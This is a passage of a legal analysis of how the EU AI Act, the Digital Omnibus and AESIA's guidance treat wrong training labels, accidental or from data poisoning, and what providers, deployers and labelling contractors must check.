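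Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act requires the data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors" in view of the system's intended purpose. According to Recital 67, this includes the labels. A recital helps courts interpret a law and creates no duties of its own, but Article 10(2) itself lists annotation and labelling among the practices that a provider has to manage.

The reference to the intended purpose also extends the requirement to outdated labels, such as refusals under the old income limit, because the system is meant to decide under the current limit.

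The words "to the best extent possible" make this a duty to try hard. The Act sets no maximum flip rate, and a provider that has checked its labels carefully does not break the law just because one wrong label remains. But providers must do more than what is convenient, and one that has never checked a label will find it difficult to show that it did its best. Recital 67 mentions that providers can hire outside companies to verify data integrity, so a small company cannot easily claim that it lacked the expertise.

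### Feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. It isn't clear that this covers a wrong label in the training data, because the wording suggests faults that occur while the system is running. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that research on robustness without an attacker often deals with differences between the training data and the data a system receives later, for example after a hospital buys a new X-ray machine.

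The same paragraph of the Act covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group of applicants. If the company retrains the system using its past decisions as labels, the bias can grow.

A small error in the training labels can grow quickly. Suppose 60% of applicants with a certain profile qualify for aid, but the office wrongly refuses a fifth of those who do. The records then show an approval rate of 48%. A model that learns this rate and refuses anyone whose estimated chance of approval is below 50% will refuse every applicant with that profile, which raises wrongful refusals from 12% of these applicants to 60%. If its refusals are then combined with an equal number of the old decisions to form the next training set, the approval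 rate in the data falls to 24%.

The duty to deal with feedback loops applies to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Article 10 separately requires providers to examine their data for harmful bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. A provider that retrains its system once a year would therefore gain little by arguing that the system does not "continue to learn".

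### Data poisoning and "where appropriate"

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they work. The provider's technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures against manipulation of the training data. The provision covers attacks rather than honest mistakes, so it does not apply to the official who misread the rules.

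It is less clear whether a dishonest labelling contractor is an unauthorised third party, since the provider authorised the contractor to write labels. AESIA reads the phrase broadly and includes insiders who act outside their assigned functions. This makes sense, because permission to label photographs does not cover labelling them falsely. The paragraph containing the phrase also lists data poisoning as an attack, without specifying who must carry it out.

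The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that this paragraph includes an element of proportionality, because solutions must suit the risks and circumstances. The words "where appropriate" allow further discretion. A hospital that has two of its own doctors label every scan separately, and records who entered each label, could reasonably decide that it needs no special software against label flipping, but a company that buys labels from an anonymous crowd could not. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page mentions measures against data poisoning without this qualification, but the Commission marks its summaries as not legally binding.

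Article 15(5) requires defences against attackers only "where appropriate", a phrase that Article 10(3) does not contain. A provider may therefore have good reasons to omit such a defence and still have to look for errors in its data.

The two articles also differ in how a provider can show that it complies. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, some high-risk systems that meet that law's requirements also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. The rule does not cover data quality, so a company could lawfully rely on it for cybersecurity and still break the law by failing to check its labels.

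A provider can't tell which article a wrong label falls under until it has found the label. If 40 photographs carry the wrong name, the provider has to find them first, and only an investigation can then show whether somebody entered the names on purpose. The provider should respond to an attack by closing the attacker's access and rechecking everything that person touched. If the cause was a misunderstanding, it should correct the instructions and recheck every label written under them.

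### Who has to check

The provider has the main responsibility. It chooses the training data and must meet Articles 10 and 15 before it sells the system. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower, and the European Union's Omnibus extends this rule to somewhat larger firms.

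A deployer, the organisation that uses the system, normally has no part in training it. But if the deployer carries out the final training itself, according to AESIA, all the provider's data security measures apply to the deployer too. For example, an employer that retrains a ready-made face-recognition system on photographs of its own staff would have to check that each photograph is labelled with the right name.

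The companies that supply labels also have duties. Article 25(4) requires the provider to make a written agreement with any third party whose services or components it uses in a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This probably covers labelling contractors. The provider can use the agreement to demand a record of who labelled each batch and the right to have someone else check a sample. The Omnibus adds breaches of Article 25(4) to the offences that can lead to a fine.

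The rule on written agreements exempts third parties that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence. A free public collection of medical images may fall under this exemption, although the exemption does not mention datasets. If it does, the provider of a system trained on the images has no contract to rely on. The provider's duty under Article 10 remains the same, so it has to do more of the checking itself.

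### Privacy rules that make checking harder

In AESIA's public-aid example, the provider is a small company that receives ten years of completely anonymised decisions from the Spanish state administration. Anonymisation protects the applicants, but it also means the provider can't look up the file behind a suspicious refusal, because nothing in the record shows whose application it was.

Under Recital 67, the duty to keep data free of errors should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques, so the provider does not have to give up anonymisation. It is better for the administration to check the labels before it removes the names. It can draw a random sample, have a second caseworker decide those cases again, and give the provider the error rates for each group. If the administration has already deleted the link to the original files, the source is unsecured even though it is a government.

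Checks for particular groups may require sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity or health. The Omnibus moves the rules on such data into a new Article 4a, which allows providers to process it to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, document why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

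Providers also may not give other parties access to this sensitive data, which conflicts with the usual advice to have outsiders check the labels. A provider can reduce the conflict by having outside reviewers judge whether each label is right without seeing the person's ethnicity, and then having its own staff compare error rates across ethnic groups. This works badly if the label depends on the sensitive data, as it does when an applicant qualifies because of a disability.

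### AESIA's controls for label sources

AESIA's cybersecurity guide lists eight weaknesses of training data, including "using incorrect data labelling source". It names two controls for this weakness. The provider should review and monitor all connections with outside systems that send it data, and can use nearest-neighbour relabelling if the labels are unreliable and there is no alternative.

Reviewing the connections will help against an intruder who changes labels on the way to the provider, but not against a supplier that sends false labels through a secure connection. This part of the guide omits the most obvious control, which is to have somebody who doesn't work for the supplier label a random sample again. These independent labels would also help the provider decide whether its relabelling algorithm does more good than harm.

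Some of the guide's other controls are also useful for checking labels. AESIA recommends keeping data sources under version control so that the provider can see who changed what. It also advises providers to monitor the training data for changes in its distribution, which could reveal that one office has suddenly begun to refuse far more applicants. This monitoring would be less likely to reveal a complete swap of Marta's and Luis's names, because each name would still have 20 photographs.

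For datasets too small to resist poisoning, AESIA also suggests data augmentation, which creates new examples by making small changes to existing ones, such as turning or cropping a photograph. This could give false comfort, because the copies normally keep the original's label. If 11 of an employee's 20 photographs carry a colleague's name, making ten versions of each photograph gives 110 wrong labels out of 200, so the wrong name still has the majority.

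In the attendance example, the provider plans quarterly internal reviews, a yearly external audit, and automatic security scans whenever it adds new training data. The example does not specify how the design team will protect the system against label flipping. A security scan can find known software flaws, but it will not detect that a photograph of Marta is labeled with Luis's name, so somebody has to compare the faces with the names.

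### Accidental errors and the separate data guide

AESIA's glossary counts innocent errors as label flipping, but the chapter on data security refers readers to another guide for unintentional changes. This division follows the Act, since the cybersecurity guide covers Article 15 and accidental errors fall mainly under Article 10. The division is sensible for a set of guides, but it is a poor way to organise the work because two teams might each assume that the other is checking the labels.

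The same difficulty arises in *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a training course on AI and data protection. The chapter defines cybersecurity as protection from deliberate interference, but it lists integrity as a core principle, which means that nobody should alter information "either maliciously or accidentally". The glossary's broad approach to label flipping is close to this principle.

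AESIA's guide recommends a table that shows, for each asset and weakness, who does the work, who is accountable, whom to consult and whom to inform. A provider could solve the problem by listing the label file as one asset in this table and making one person, who would need both guides, accountable for the file's accuracy, whatever the cause of an error.

Providers should not infer too much from the glossary's exact wording, because parts of the guide seem older than its revision date of December 2025. For example, its entry on general-purpose AI quotes a definition and a recital using their numbers from an earlier draft of the Act. The instruction to consider accidental errors is still sound, and Article 10 independently supports it.

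### Guidance from ENISA, NIST and CISA

AESIA recommends reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. As AESIA describes them, the first, from December 2020, maps threats to AI systems. *Securing Machine Learning*, from December 2021, links threats to security controls, as AESIA's own tables do. A report from March 2023 surveys existing and planned standards and points to possible gaps.

AESIA refers to an early NIST draft for a classification of attacks. NIST's newer taxonomy, from 2025, distinguishes more carefully between attackers who control labels and those who control examples. It helps in listing possible attackers, but because it classifies attacks, it gives little help with a clerk's honest mistakes.

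The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies published guidance on AI data security in May 2025. It emphasizes where data comes from and recommends hashes and digital signatures to detect later changes. It also covers data drift, a gradual change in data over time that can happen without an attack. A provider that follows all of this advice is better protected against intruders but still needs independent checks to find a supplier's errors.

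### The new dates

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause in AI regulation. The dates now depend on the type of system:

| System | When Articles 10 and 15 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as benefits and recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
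| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Omnibus takes machinery out of the ordinary rules for high-risk products and requires the Commission to add similar rules to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

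Under the exception for existing systems, the duties in Articles 10 and 15 may never apply to an attendance system that a company sells before December 2027 and never significantly redesigns. New copies of the same model are exempt too. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining on corrected labels is a significant design change. If it is, a provider that repairs its model would take on duties it could avoid by leaving the errors in place. It would be better for regulators to treat retraining that only corrects labels as a repair rather than a significant design change.

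The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to protect it with security measures that suit the risk. Personal data includes the names and photographs in an attendance system, and aid records that still identify the applicants. An employer that knows its data contains wrong names can't wait until December 2027 to correct them.

### Standards still to come

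A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Such a standard could specify details of label checking that the Act leaves open, such as how many labels to check and when two reviewers are necessary.

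These standards are late, which lawmakers gave as one of the main reasons for moving the dates, along with slow progress in setting up national authorities. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a standard for the cybersecurity of AI systems (draft prEN 18282) and another for the quality and governance of datasets (draft prEN 18284). A provider may learn something useful by following a draft, but doing so gives it no legal presumption of conformity.

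Two standards could reproduce the split between AESIA's guides. If the cybersecurity standard covered only deliberate flips and the dataset standard only accidental ones, a provider would have to guess the cause of a flip before it knew which rules to follow. The drafters could avoid this by requiring a single label check that both standards refer to.

Until the standards are ready, AESIA points providers to ISO/IEC 27001 and 27017, two general standards for information security and cloud services. These can help protect a file of labels from tampering, but they are not designed to show whether the labels are correct. Under the Omnibus, the Commission is also expected to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which could explain how much checking "to the best extent possible" requires. A provider that starts now should record how it drew its samples, who checked them, how many errors they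 found and what it did about those errors, since it will need this evidence under any version of the standards.
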